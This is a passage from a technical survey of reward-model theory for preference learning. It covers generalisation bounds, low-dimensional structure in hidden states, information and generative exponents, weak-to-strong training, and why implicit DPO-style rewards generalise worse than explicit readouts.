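### A fixed list of responses and perfect training

The theorem assumes that every prompt has the same list of responses and that annotators compare each response with the others often enough. The bound contains the square root of the number of responses, divided by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian. With 100 responses compared equally often, this factor is about 500. In an example with four responses, Luo and colleagues show that if one response appears in only a single comparison, the factor grows in proportion to N, so more data on the other responses cannot reduce the bound. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows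 more than 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, and almost none of them will appear in a comparison.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, avoid the list by treating each prompt and response together as one input. They point out that a typical data set for language models compares each response only once, so nobody can estimate a separate score for each response. They instead assume a known d-dimensional embedding of prompt and response, and fit a ReLU network that turns the embedding into a reward. By contrast, *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) combines a network's score with a free utility for each item, which makes sense for items that are compared many times.

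Their bound is on the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, capped so that one very confident mistake cannot make it infinite. Up to logarithms, the bound falls as n^(−(1+a)β/((1+a)β+d)), where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how rarely the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain. With d = 10 and β = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times the data at a = 0 and 11 times at a = 1, which matches the best possible rate in the earlier table. With d = 4,096 and the same β, it takes at least 2^1025 times the data for any a.

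This condition favours preference probabilities away from 0 and 1, because near-certain outcomes make it hard to estimate a reward from training pairs. The margin condition favours probabilities away from 1/2, because near-ties make it hard to choose a response after training. Preferences of 70% to 90% would satisfy both conditions.

Wills and colleagues also treat the prompt and response as one input. For ReLU networks with β at most 1, they bound the approximation error by (width × depth)^(−4β/d), up to constants and logarithms in the network's size. With β = 1 and d = 4,096, halving this bound takes a network whose width times depth is 2^1024 times as large. They then add the sampling error and the part of the loss that no reward can remove, which they measure by the triangle-curl. They don't choose the network's size as a function of n, so their result gives no rate of convergence.

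Training may not find the best network, and the three analyses treat this possibility differently. Luo and colleagues assume it does find the best network and leave optimisation outside the scope of their study. Sun and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and require the training loss to come within a tolerance of its minimum, though this tolerance shrinks as the amount of data grows. Wills and colleagues add the optimisation error to their bound. None of them shows that gradient descent achieves a small enough error.

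Developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, so *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses models whose loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. A network stopped this early stays close to its pretrained starting point, which plays no role in the smoothness-based theories.

### When the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface

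The rates improve greatly if the inputs lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is much smaller than d. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, sits in three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that the surface's dimension then replaces d in the rate for ordinary regression with ReLU networks.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended this approach to preferences. Annotators in their model choose between two candidates and a fixed reference option. Setting the reference option's reward to zero fixes the absolute level of the rewards. The true reward has the form f(ψ(x, y)), where ψ maps the input to a small number k of features, and both f and ψ have smoothness β. Their theorem gives a squared error of order K^(−2β/(2β+2k)) for K comparisons, up to logarithmic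 factors, whatever the dimension of the input. At this rate, with β = 2 and k = 10, halving the squared error takes 64 times as many comparisons.

The theorem cannot be true as stated. Any smooth reward satisfies its assumption with a single feature, because ψ can be the reward itself and f can leave it unchanged. The theorem would then imply that halving the error takes less than three times the data for every reward with β = 2, in any number of dimensions, which contradicts the limit from classical statistics. The result is plausible if ψ is known in advance or is much easier to learn than f. For a reward model, this means pretraining would have to supply most of ψ.

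Measurements on language models suggest that their hidden states lie near low-dimensional surfaces. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. Across six models with hidden states of 768 to 2,048 numbers, the estimate peaked at 19 to 22. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a range of 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 numbers. The input layer is an exception, as *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports that raw token embeddings don't fit this description. The estimates in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* were also anomalous at the input layer, but well behaved from the first layer onwards.

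With a dimension of 20 instead of 4,096, halving the squared error takes 4,096 times as much data under Luo and colleagues' rate, down from 2^2050 times, and 64 times as much at the best possible rate. This low dimension is the most promising explanation that the smoothness-based theory offers. It differs from the low effective dimension discussed for linear readouts, because a curved 20-dimensional surface can bend through all 4,096 directions, so a linear readout would still have to estimate thousands of weights.

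Methods based on neighbouring points tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high and the sample is limited, so 20 may be too low. The bound also assumes that the reward varies smoothly along the surface. Changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the reward is smooth only if the backbone places the two answers far enough apart. Smoothness therefore depends partly on the pretrained model, and a bound that assumes it assumes some of what it is meant to explain.

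### Numerically meaningful bounds

With realistic amounts of data, the bounds worked out so far for reward models are vacuous. They guarantee no more than we would know without any data, for example by guaranteeing a minimum ranking accuracy below 50%. *VRM* (2026) instead uses the PAC-Bayes method to bound the share of pairs that a reward model misranks. The developer fixes a probability distribution over possible models before seeing the data, and the bound includes a penalty for how far the trained model departs from it. Whether the bound beats guessing depends on how large this penalty is for an actual trained model.

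One version of the method measures the departure by compression. If C bits are enough to describe how training changed the model, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy on new data from the same source is at least

training accuracy − √( (C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of training examples. The size of the pretrained model does not matter, because the bound charges only for the change. This is the main advantage over the smoothness-based theory, which ignores pretraining.

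In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang used a version of this bound for models trained on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, and trained a teacher with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while changing far fewer numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.

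The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's on four kinds of task, and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The data sets were large, from about 439,000 examples for general knowledge to 2.5 million for database queries. The extreme compression was also essential, since the bounds were vacuous with ordinary LoRA on the same model, even at the smallest possible matrix size.

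Zhu, Alur and Kang did not study preferences, and none of the works discussed here reports a non-vacuous bound for a language model trained to predict preferences. But the formula suggests that such a bound is possible for a readout on a frozen backbone. Suppose a developer rounds each of 4,096 weights to one of five values, so that the readout takes about 9,500 bits. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 57 percentage points with 10,000 comparisons, which makes the bound vacuous, and 13 points with 200,000. If the rounded readout ordered 75% of the 200,000 training pairs correctly, the developer could guarantee an accuracy of at least 62% on new pairs.

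The guarantee would require independent comparisons, and it would cover only agreement with annotators on new pairs from the same source. Training the whole backbone is a much harder case. Even if describing the changes took just one bit for each of eight billion weights, it would take about 30 billion comparisons to reduce the penalty to 30 percentage points.

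## Learning the features first and the readout second

The smoothness-based theories mostly assume that training finds a good network. Higuchi and colleagues instead follow a specific training procedure step by step and count the samples it needs to find the right features. To make the analysis tractable, they study a reward that depends on a single hidden direction of the input.

### A reward with one hidden direction

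In their model, an input x stands for a prompt and a response together and consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The true reward is

r*(x) = σ*(θ* · x),

where θ* is now a direction in the input space, a vector of length 1, and the link function σ* is a polynomial with an upper limit. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the single number u = θ* · x determines the reward. The learner does not know θ*. For each input it sees a noisy score y = r*(x) + ζ, where the noise ζ is uniform between −τ and τ. These labels are numbers, not comparisons, which is the main gap between the model and preference learning.

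The reward model is a network with N neurons,

r(x) = (1/N) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

The neurons' outputs are the features and the weights aⱼ are the readout. Each wⱼ has length 1 and starts in a random direction. In the first stage, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the wⱼ, using each sample once, while the readout stays fixed at random signs. The second stage freezes the wⱼ, draws random bⱼ, and fits the readout by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a weight on each sample and a penalty on large coefficients.

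For example, with the link σ*(u) = 6u² − u⁴, the reward is 0 at u = 0, rises to its maximum of 9 at u = ±√3 ≈ ±1.73, and is negative beyond ±2.45.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

Let m = w · θ* be the alignment of a neuron with the hidden direction. Then |m| is close to 1 for a neuron that has learned the direction and about 1/√d for a random neuron, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. Training therefore starts from a very weak alignment, and how fast m grows depends on the shape of the link.

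The Hermite polynomials describe that shape. The first four after the constant He₀ = 1 are

He₁ = u, He₂ = u² − 1, He₃ = u³ − 3u, He₄ = u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

If u is a standard normal number, the average of Heᵢ(u) · Heⱼ(u) is zero when i ≠ j and i! when i = j, where Heᵢ is the i-th Hermite polynomial. Any function f for which f(u) has finite variance is a sum of multiples of these polynomials, and the coefficient of Heᵢ is 1/i! times the average of f(u) · Heᵢ(u).

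These polynomials also determine how much a neuron can learn from its small alignment. The average of Heᵢ(θ* · x) · Heᵢ(w · x) is i! · mⁱ, so a component of degree i in the reward pulls the neuron towards θ* with a strength proportional to m^(i−1). When m is 1/64, a component of degree 2 pulls with a strength of about 1/64 and one of degree 4 with about 1/262,000. The lowest degree present in the reward therefore dominates. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) calls this degree the information exponent.

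The example link equals 3 − He₄(u), so its information exponent is 4. It has no degree-2 component because 6u² · (u² − 1) and u⁴ · (u² − 1) both average 12 and so cancel. The reward rises as u moves away from zero and then drops steeply, and these effects balance on average.

A rough calculation shows how the number of samples needed grows with the exponent k. With step size η, the pull adds about η · m^(k−1) to m at each step. Each sample also moves w in irrelevant directions by a squared length of about η²d, and rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks m by about η²dm/2. For the pull to exceed this shrinkage at the start, η must be at most about d^(−k/2). m then takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to grow from 1/√d to a sizeable value, so the total is about d^(k−1) samples. With k = 2, m grows exponentially and the total is about d, up to a logarithm. Ben Arous and colleagues found that, except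 for the simplest tasks, almost all of the data is used in this initial search.

### The generative exponent

The information exponent describes what a learner can find by correlating the label itself with functions of the input. But the learner can transform the label first. For the example link, the square is

(σ*)² = 33 + 96 He₂ + 66 He₄ + 16 He₆ + He₈,

which has a large component of degree 2. A learner that uses y² in place of y faces a problem with exponent 2 instead of 4.

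Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, defined the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. For the example it is exactly 2. It cannot be 1, because u and −u give the same reward, so no function of the reward has a component proportional to u. The number of samples needed for d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms, shows how much this matters:

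| Method | Order | Samples for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Online SGD on the raw score | d³ | 69 billion |
| Best method that only correlates the raw score with functions of the input | d² | 17 million |
| Online SGD after a suitable transformation of the score | d | 4,096 |

Every polynomial link has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so assuming a polynomial reward excludes the hard cases. Damian and colleagues give u²e^(−u²) as an example with a generative exponent of 4. They prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d² samples for such a link, although a method that tried every direction would need only about d. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) presents a gradient-based method for any generative exponent.

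### How reward weighting transforms the label

Higuchi and colleagues get the transformation from the way developers use the reward. Since the final policy favours responses with high scores, errors on those responses matter most, so they train on the weighted loss

e^(y/β₁) · (y − r(x))²,

where β₁ is the temperature during the first stage. At the start the network's output is small, and each sample pushes wⱼ in proportion to y · e^(y/β₁) rather than y. Expanding the exponential gives

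y · e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The y² term contains the degree-2 component that y lacks. Label noise only adds a constant, τ²/3, to the average of y² at a given input, so it does not hide this component.

For the example link, the signal approaches 192/β₁ at high temperatures, where 192 is the average of (σ*)² · He₂. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so by the theorem a constant fraction of the neurons find the direction after about β₁²d samples, up to constants and logarithms. Reaching an alignment of 1 − ε then takes about β₁²d/ε² samples. For a general link, the power of β₁ depends on which power of the reward first reaches the generative exponent.

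For the neurons to use the signal, their activation function σ must also have a component of the right degree, here 2. A network whose neurons computed −He₄ would not recover the direction this way, even though −He₄ matches the example reward up to a constant.

There are other ways to get the transformation besides weighting. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) showed that taking two gradient steps on the same sample has a similar effect. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, showed that updating the readout before the first layer also works. The readout update adds a term proportional to y to each aⱼ, and the next update to wⱼ multiplies this by y again, which produces y². If the readout's learning rate is too small, the y² term is too weak and the number of samples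 needed returns to the one set by the information exponent. Developers who train the backbone and the readout together may therefore get some of this benefit without weighting, although the theorem covers only a small network with numerical labels.

### Why the temperature should not start too low

A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so the y² term disappears. Earlier analyses of exponential transformations required a temperature that grows with a power of log d, which weakens the signal as d grows. Higuchi and colleagues proved that a threshold independent of d is enough.

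They also argue that a very low temperature is harmful early on, because the updates then depend on a few misleading samples with high scores. Their theorem covers only temperatures above the threshold, so this argument explains why training might fail below it but doesn't prove that it does. For the example link, the degree-2 signal stays positive at every temperature, but fewer samples contribute to it as the temperature falls.

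We can measure this with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If all weights are equal, it equals the actual number of samples. For the example link with noise between −1 and 1, it is about 0.13 · β₁^1.5 times the actual number when β₁ is small. With 10,000 samples, the effective sample size is about 41 at β₁ = 0.1 and 1.3 at β₁ = 0.01. It is smaller than the actual number partly because few inputs have a reward near the maximum, and partly because the weights favour samples whose noise happened to be positive.

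Once the neurons have aligned with the direction, the temperature can be lowered. Higuchi and colleagues therefore use a separate temperature, β₂, for the second stage and the final policy. They compare this to the practice of gradually lowering the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

### The value gap and its three parts

In the second stage, the problem resembles the one with fixed features, except that success is measured by the policy's true reward. Higuchi and colleagues compare the learned policy, which weights each input by e^(r(x)/β₂), with a target policy that uses the true reward r* at a temperature β*. The target has a temperature because open-ended writing rarely calls for a single best answer. The value gap is the target policy's average true reward minus the learned policy's, and it is the sum of three parts.

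If the temperatures β₂ and β* differ, the two policies would differ even with a perfect reward model. At a low temperature β, the average reward in the example is about 9 − β/2, so a policy at 0.2 earns about 0.05 less than one at 0.1.

A fitted polynomial can be very inaccurate far from the data, so the analysis truncates the inputs to those within a radius R, measured in the subspace that the neurons and θ* span. This adds an error of at most a constant times β₂.

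**Learning error.** This part depends on the fitted readout. With T samples in the second stage, its bound for the example link is a constant times

M · D · [ β₂^(−1.75) · (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) · (Tδ)^(−1/4) ],

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. M is the largest absolute reward within the radius, and D measures coverage. The first term in the brackets is the error from having a finite number of imperfectly aligned neurons, and the second is the error from having a finite sample.

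The sampling term depends on β₂ for two reasons. The policy divides every error in the reward by β₂ before exponentiating it, which contributes a factor of 1/β₂. The weights also make the effective sample size proportional to β₂^1.5, as in the first stage, and the prediction error in this bound falls only with the fourth root of that size. Halving β₂ therefore multiplies the sampling term by 2 × 2^0.375, or about 2.6. Undoing this takes about 45 times as many samples, a factor of 16 for the division by β₂ and 2.8 for the smaller effective sample. Halving β₂ also multiplies the approximation term by 3.4. Undoing that takes 3.4 times as many neurons and a misalignment ε that is 3.4 times smaller. The smaller ε needs about 11 times as many samples in the first stage.

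These figures leave out the coverage factor D, which compares the weighted training distribution with every policy on a path from the target policy to the learned one. D is close to 1 only if the training distribution and all these policies put their weight in similar places. Because the path ends at the learned policy, D depends on the fitted reward and can also change as β₂ falls. Higuchi and colleagues assume an upper limit on D. They call a temperature admissible if the learning error stays within a chosen tolerance, and recommend the admissible temperature with the smallest remaining cost.

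The bound is useful for how it depends on β₂, but its value is too large to be useful. With 100 neurons, R must be at least about 10. At u = 10 the example reward is −9,400, so M is 9,400. At β₂ = 0.1, the result that links prediction error to policy value multiplies the root-mean-square error by at least 188,000. An error of 0.0001 would then give a bound of about 19, while ignoring the reward model loses only about 6, because the average reward before optimisation is 3. Higuchi and colleagues ran no experiments.

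### Weighting by a proxy reward

The scheme above uses each sample's observed score as its weight. Developers more often have a learned reward model that can score any response, so Higuchi and colleagues also analyse weighting each sample by e^(r₀(x)/β₂), where r₀ is a frozen proxy reward. In their theorem, r₀ is the network with the random readout it had in the first stage.

Because the true reward varies along one direction, the inputs whose reward is within about β₂ of the maximum form thin slabs, which contain a share of the reference inputs proportional to √β₂. An imperfect proxy can vary along every direction that the neurons span, and its best-scoring inputs may all lie in a small region around one point. With s directions, the share of inputs in that region may fall as fast as β₂^s. The regression then depends on very few samples, and the true reward may not be high at those samples.

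Suppose the effective sample size falls as β₂^κ. Undoing the effect of halving β₂ on the sampling term then takes 16 × 2^κ times as many samples, again leaving out the coverage factor:

| Weights | κ | Increase in samples after halving β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy identical to the true reward | 0.5 | 23 times |
| Observed noisy scores | 1.5 | 45 times |
| Proxy over 2 directions, worst case | 2 | 64 times |
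| Proxy over 10 directions, worst case | 10 | 16,384 times |

A perfect proxy would be more efficient than the observed scores, because it would not favour samples whose scores were raised by noise. The added inefficiency comes from variation in irrelevant directions. If the proxy has a smooth peak inside the allowed region, κ is only half the number of directions, which reduces the last figure to 512 times. Higuchi and colleagues see this as one statistical cause of over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

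### From scores to comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can recover a score-like quantity from comparisons. Suppose a response x meets a random opponent x′. Its win rate is

W(x) = average over x′ of sigmoid(r*(x) − r*(x′)).

Raising r*(x) raises the sigmoid for every opponent, so the win rate W is a strictly increasing function of the true reward and depends on x only through the same hidden direction. In the example, a response with reward 0 wins about 19% of its comparisons, one with reward 5 about 70%, and one with reward 9 about 93%. Damian and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition that holds here, a one-to-one transformation of the label leaves the generative exponent unchanged, so exact win rates have the same exponent as the reward.

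Developers do not have exact win rates, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses them implicitly. At the start of training, all scores are close to zero, so the loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal strength. The average push on a response over random opponents is proportional to W(x) − 1/2, so the win rate takes the place of y in the first stage.

For the example link, this helps because the sigmoid flattens out for large differences, so the steep drop in reward at large u no longer cancels the earlier rise. The average of W · He₂ is about 0.17, so the information exponent of the win rate is 2, and comparisons should reveal the direction after about d samples without any weighting. If all the rewards were much closer together, the sigmoid would be nearly linear over their differences and this signal would almost disappear.

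This argument covers only the first steps of training, and several things still need proof:

- **Later training.** The network scores both responses with the same weights, and the outcome depends on the hidden direction in each of them. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to labels that depend on several directions, but a proof would have to follow gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss.
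- **Other links.** A single comparison has only two outcomes, and every function of a two-valued label is a straight line, so no transformation can lower the exponent. The win rate could have a higher exponent than the reward does. Damian and colleagues give an example of a yes-or-no label with a generative exponent of 4.
- **Opponents.** In real data both responses answer the same prompt, so the opponent is not independent of x, and the win rate also depends on the prompt.
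- **The second stage.** The value-gap bounds rely on ridge regression with numerical scores. A version for comparisons would need weighted logistic regression, with its problems of low curvature and separable data.

### A pretrained subspace

So far the network has started from random directions, which leaves out pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) uses similar tools to study a network whose initial directions already carry some information about the relevant features. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues described in 2023, a strong language model fine-tuned on a weaker model's outputs can do better on the task than the weaker model. An earlier theory, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), also covers feature learning in this setting but gives the strong model no pretrained knowledge.

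In Awano and Suzuki's model, the true reward is a sum of K parts, one for each task, and each part depends on its own hidden direction θₖ. Pretraining has given the strong model an s-dimensional subspace Vₖ that contains θₖ for each task, but the strong model has not yet learned which direction in Vₖ is θₖ. The weak model is a small network that has learned the direction of one target task. The strong model generates inputs that lie almost entirely in that task's subspace, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on the transformed score z · e^z, where z is the weak model's score limited to the range from −1/log d to 1/log d.

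Awano and Suzuki proved that a constant fraction of the target neurons align with the target direction after about s^1.5 samples, a number that depends on the subspace and not on d, apart from logarithms. The proof assumes that the target link is an even polynomial with an information exponent above 2. For a link with information exponent 4, the orders of magnitude are:

| Training | Order | d = 1,024, s = 128 | d = 4,096, s = 20 |
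|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, random start | d³ | 1.1 billion | 69 billion |
| Raw scores, start in the subspace | d²s | 134 million | 336 million |
| Transformed scores, random start | d | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Transformed scores, start and inputs in the subspace | s^1.5 | 1,448 | 89 |

Starting in the subspace improves the initial alignment from about 1/√d to 1/√s, and keeping the inputs in it removes most of the noise from irrelevant directions. If every input lay exactly in the subspace, about s samples would be enough. The exponent is 1.5 because rare inputs outside the subspace can disrupt the neurons' alignment, so the proof needs a smaller step size.

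The last column uses the dimension that measurements on language models suggest for their hidden states. But those measurements are of curved surfaces, which need not fit inside a linear subspace of the same dimension. With that caveat, this is a plausible account of how a few thousand labels could be enough to train features in a very large network. Pretraining would narrow the search to a small space, and the labels would only have to pick out a direction in it. The theorem assumes the subspaces, though, and does not show that pretraining produces them.

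The theorem also shows that neurons for the other tasks keep their directions if they overlap little with the target subspace and their tasks have many more neurons than the target, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. Ordinary fine-tuning, which Awano and Suzuki model as training on raw scores with inputs from all directions, can destroy these features. A neuron whose direction partly resembles the target starts better aligned with it than the target's own neurons, so it reaches the target direction first and no longer represents its original task.

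They tested this on synthetic data with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks whose directions had an inner product of 0.3. The link function was He₄, and 90% of the inputs came from the target subspace. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target neurons that started with the right signs and sufficient alignment had reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction. The other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

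This comparison changes both the inputs and the transformation of the scores. Going by the orders of magnitude in the table, the transformation alone accounts for most of the gain in speed, because s = 128 is too large for s^1.5 to be below d. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much the subspace saves, although the concentrated inputs probably help to preserve the other task's features.

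The weak model's errors limit how accurately the strong model can align with the target. In this theory, the strong model surpasses the weak one because it learns the target and also retains other tasks that the weak model never learned. Burns and colleagues, however, found that a strong model can outperform its weak teacher on the same task.

Awano and Suzuki also leave out the second stage. Fitting the readout by ridge regression would undo much of the benefit, because the weak model's scores contain no information about the other tasks and the regression would shrink the readout weights for those tasks towards zero. They suggest penalising changes from the pretrained readout instead, but have not analysed this.

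## Two ways to read a reward from the same backbone

The theories so far mostly put a new function on top of the backbone, but a language model can also score responses without any new layer. An implicit reward model uses the same log ratio as direct preference optimization (DPO):

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π is the model in training, β is a positive constant, and the reference π_ref is usually a frozen copy of π from before training, so every reward starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of a response, its reward rises to β log 2, or about 0.69β. An explicit reward model, as described earlier, computes the reward as θ · φ(x, y).

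Evaluators without the reference model can use the log-probability alone, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. Implicit models also give each token a share of the reward, so developers can score unfinished answers after training only on labels for whole ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a mismatch between training, which fits the score of the full response, and later use, which relies on the scores of partial ones.

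Explicit models usually rank responses better. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an implicit model from the Tulu 3 family averaged 55.4, while four explicit models of similar size averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. These models differ in their backbones and training data, so the gap may not come from how they compute the reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed those differences by training both kinds from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same loss.

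### One step on the linear readout

Suppose the backbone is frozen and training adjusts only θ. As in the toy case with three features, a gradient step on a pair moves θ along the feature difference z. With learning rate η and a current score difference of s, it adds η · sigmoid(−s) · z. The reward of any other response, with features φ, then changes by

η · sigmoid(−s) · (φ · z).

The reward is linear in θ, so this is exact. The change depends on the learning rate, how badly the model currently ranks the training pair, and how much more the new response resembles the winner than the loser.

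Suppose the winner has features (1, 0) and the loser (0, 1), so z = (1, −1). The inner product of z with a new response's features (0.9, 0.1) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If θ starts at zero and η = 1, the first step on this pair raises the new response's reward by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The training pair's score difference is now 1, so a second step on the same pair adds only 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.22.

This calculation uses the new response's features, not its words. A response in another language would get the same increase in reward if the backbone gave it the same features. For the same reason, a wrong answer with features close to those of a right one gets almost the same increase.

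### One step on token probabilities

An implicit model with a frozen backbone learns through its unembedding matrix U, which has one row of weights per vocabulary token. The model multiplies each row by the hidden state to get a score for each next token, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 features, U has about 524 million weights, while the linear readout has 4,096.

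Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and "yes" beats "no" in a training pair. One gradient step raises the row for "yes", lowers the row for "no" and does not change the other two. The table shows the rewards after this step, with η = 1, β = 1, a hidden state of length 1 and all rewards initially zero.

| Answer | Role in training | Features | Explicit reward | Initial probability | Implicit reward |
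|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | winner | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 45% | 0.26 |
| no | loser | (0, 1) | −0.50 | 5% | −0.74 |
| sure | none | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.40 | 45% | −0.24 |
| nope | none | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.40 | 5% | −0.24 |

Both models now separate "yes" from "no" by 1. The explicit model now also gives "sure" a higher reward than "nope". The implicit model has lowered the reward of "sure", because probabilities must add up to one and the probability of "yes" has risen. The probability of "nope" falls by the same factor, so the two unseen answers remain tied.

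For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the change in reward, up to terms of order η². It is a sum over all pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden states just before the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient ρ between −2 and 2. Pairs from the winner count positively and pairs from the loser negatively. If the new response has token a and the training response has token b, then

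ρ = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − (probability of a in b's context) − (probability of b in a's context) + (overlap of the two next-token distributions).

The overlap is the sum over the vocabulary of the product of the two probabilities. With the probabilities in the table, ρ is 0.51 if both tokens are "yes" and −0.49 if one is "yes" and the other is "sure". The coefficient is most negative when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the winner.

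### Answers made of unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem about new answers. It assumes that:

- the backbone is frozen, so training changes only θ in the explicit model and U in the implicit one;
- every training response is a single token;
- each model can order all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge;
- the test responses are single tokens that never occur as responses in training.

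Both models then fit the training set perfectly in the limit, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every step, counting ties as half. The proof follows the example in the table. Two answers to one prompt share the same softmax normalisation, so it cancels from their score difference, which depends only on the two tokens' rows of U. Training never changes those rows, so they stay the same as the reference model's, and better hidden states would not help.

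The explicit model's readout converges to the maximum-margin direction discussed earlier. After enough steps, it correctly orders at least every test pair that the maximum-margin readout orders correctly. Its accuracy depends on the features. If the backbone puts "sure" near "yes" and "nope" near "no", accuracy can reach 100%, but if the features are badly arranged, the theorem guarantees no particular accuracy.

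The theorem describes an extreme case, since most tokens in a real test response also occur in the training data. Training the backbone also adds terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the weights in their experiments to test whether the prediction still held.

### Whether implicit models fail because they must also generate

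A rival explanation starts from the fact that an implicit model can raise a response's reward only by making the response more probable relative to the reference. It therefore seems that the model must learn to produce good answers, whereas an explicit model only has to recognise them, which is often easier.

Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning is flawed. A reward model is a verifier if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. One can build an implicit verifier by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling shifts all rewards for a prompt equally, so correct responses score exactly δ more than incorrect ones. The total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a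 trillion attempts, then with δ = β the verifier would do so fewer than three times in a trillion.

The factor is constant but can be large. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the value used in their experiments, it is e^10, or about 22,000. The argument still holds because ranking accuracy needs only some positive δ. The theorem shows that such a verifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

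They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices. The preferred response listed the vertices in an order that formed a cycle, and the other listed them in an order that did not. They trained both kinds of model from the language model Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200 new ones.

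| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The test accuracies differ by only two or three pairs out of 200, which does not show that the implicit model was better. But it was clearly no worse at recognising cycles, even though it generated no cycles in 1,200 samples per run, one for each training and test prompt. Its true success rate at generating them was therefore probably below about 0.3%. Difficulty in generating may still make a DPO-trained model a worse policy, but it does not explain poor ranking.

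### Paraphrased answers

Their next experiment directly tested the token-level explanation. The prompts, from Anthropic's Persona data set, ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four winning answers that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four losing answers that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained on 80 prompts, using four small language models, then tested on reworded answers, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

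Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly, on training prompts and on 40 new ones. On the reworded answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models got about 2% right. The frozen-backbone theorem predicts 50%, so training taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong answer almost every time.

The coefficient ρ may explain this. Raising the probability of "yes" after an agreeing opening leaves less probability for "certainly" in similar contexts, and lowering the probability of "no" after a disagreeing opening leaves more for "nope". When the winning and losing answers begin differently, both effects push the reworded pair towards the wrong order.

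The features were well structured before training. A maximum-margin readout computed on the original answers ordered every reworded pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. The explicit models needed only to use what pretraining had already put into the hidden states.

### Six language models on ordinary preference data

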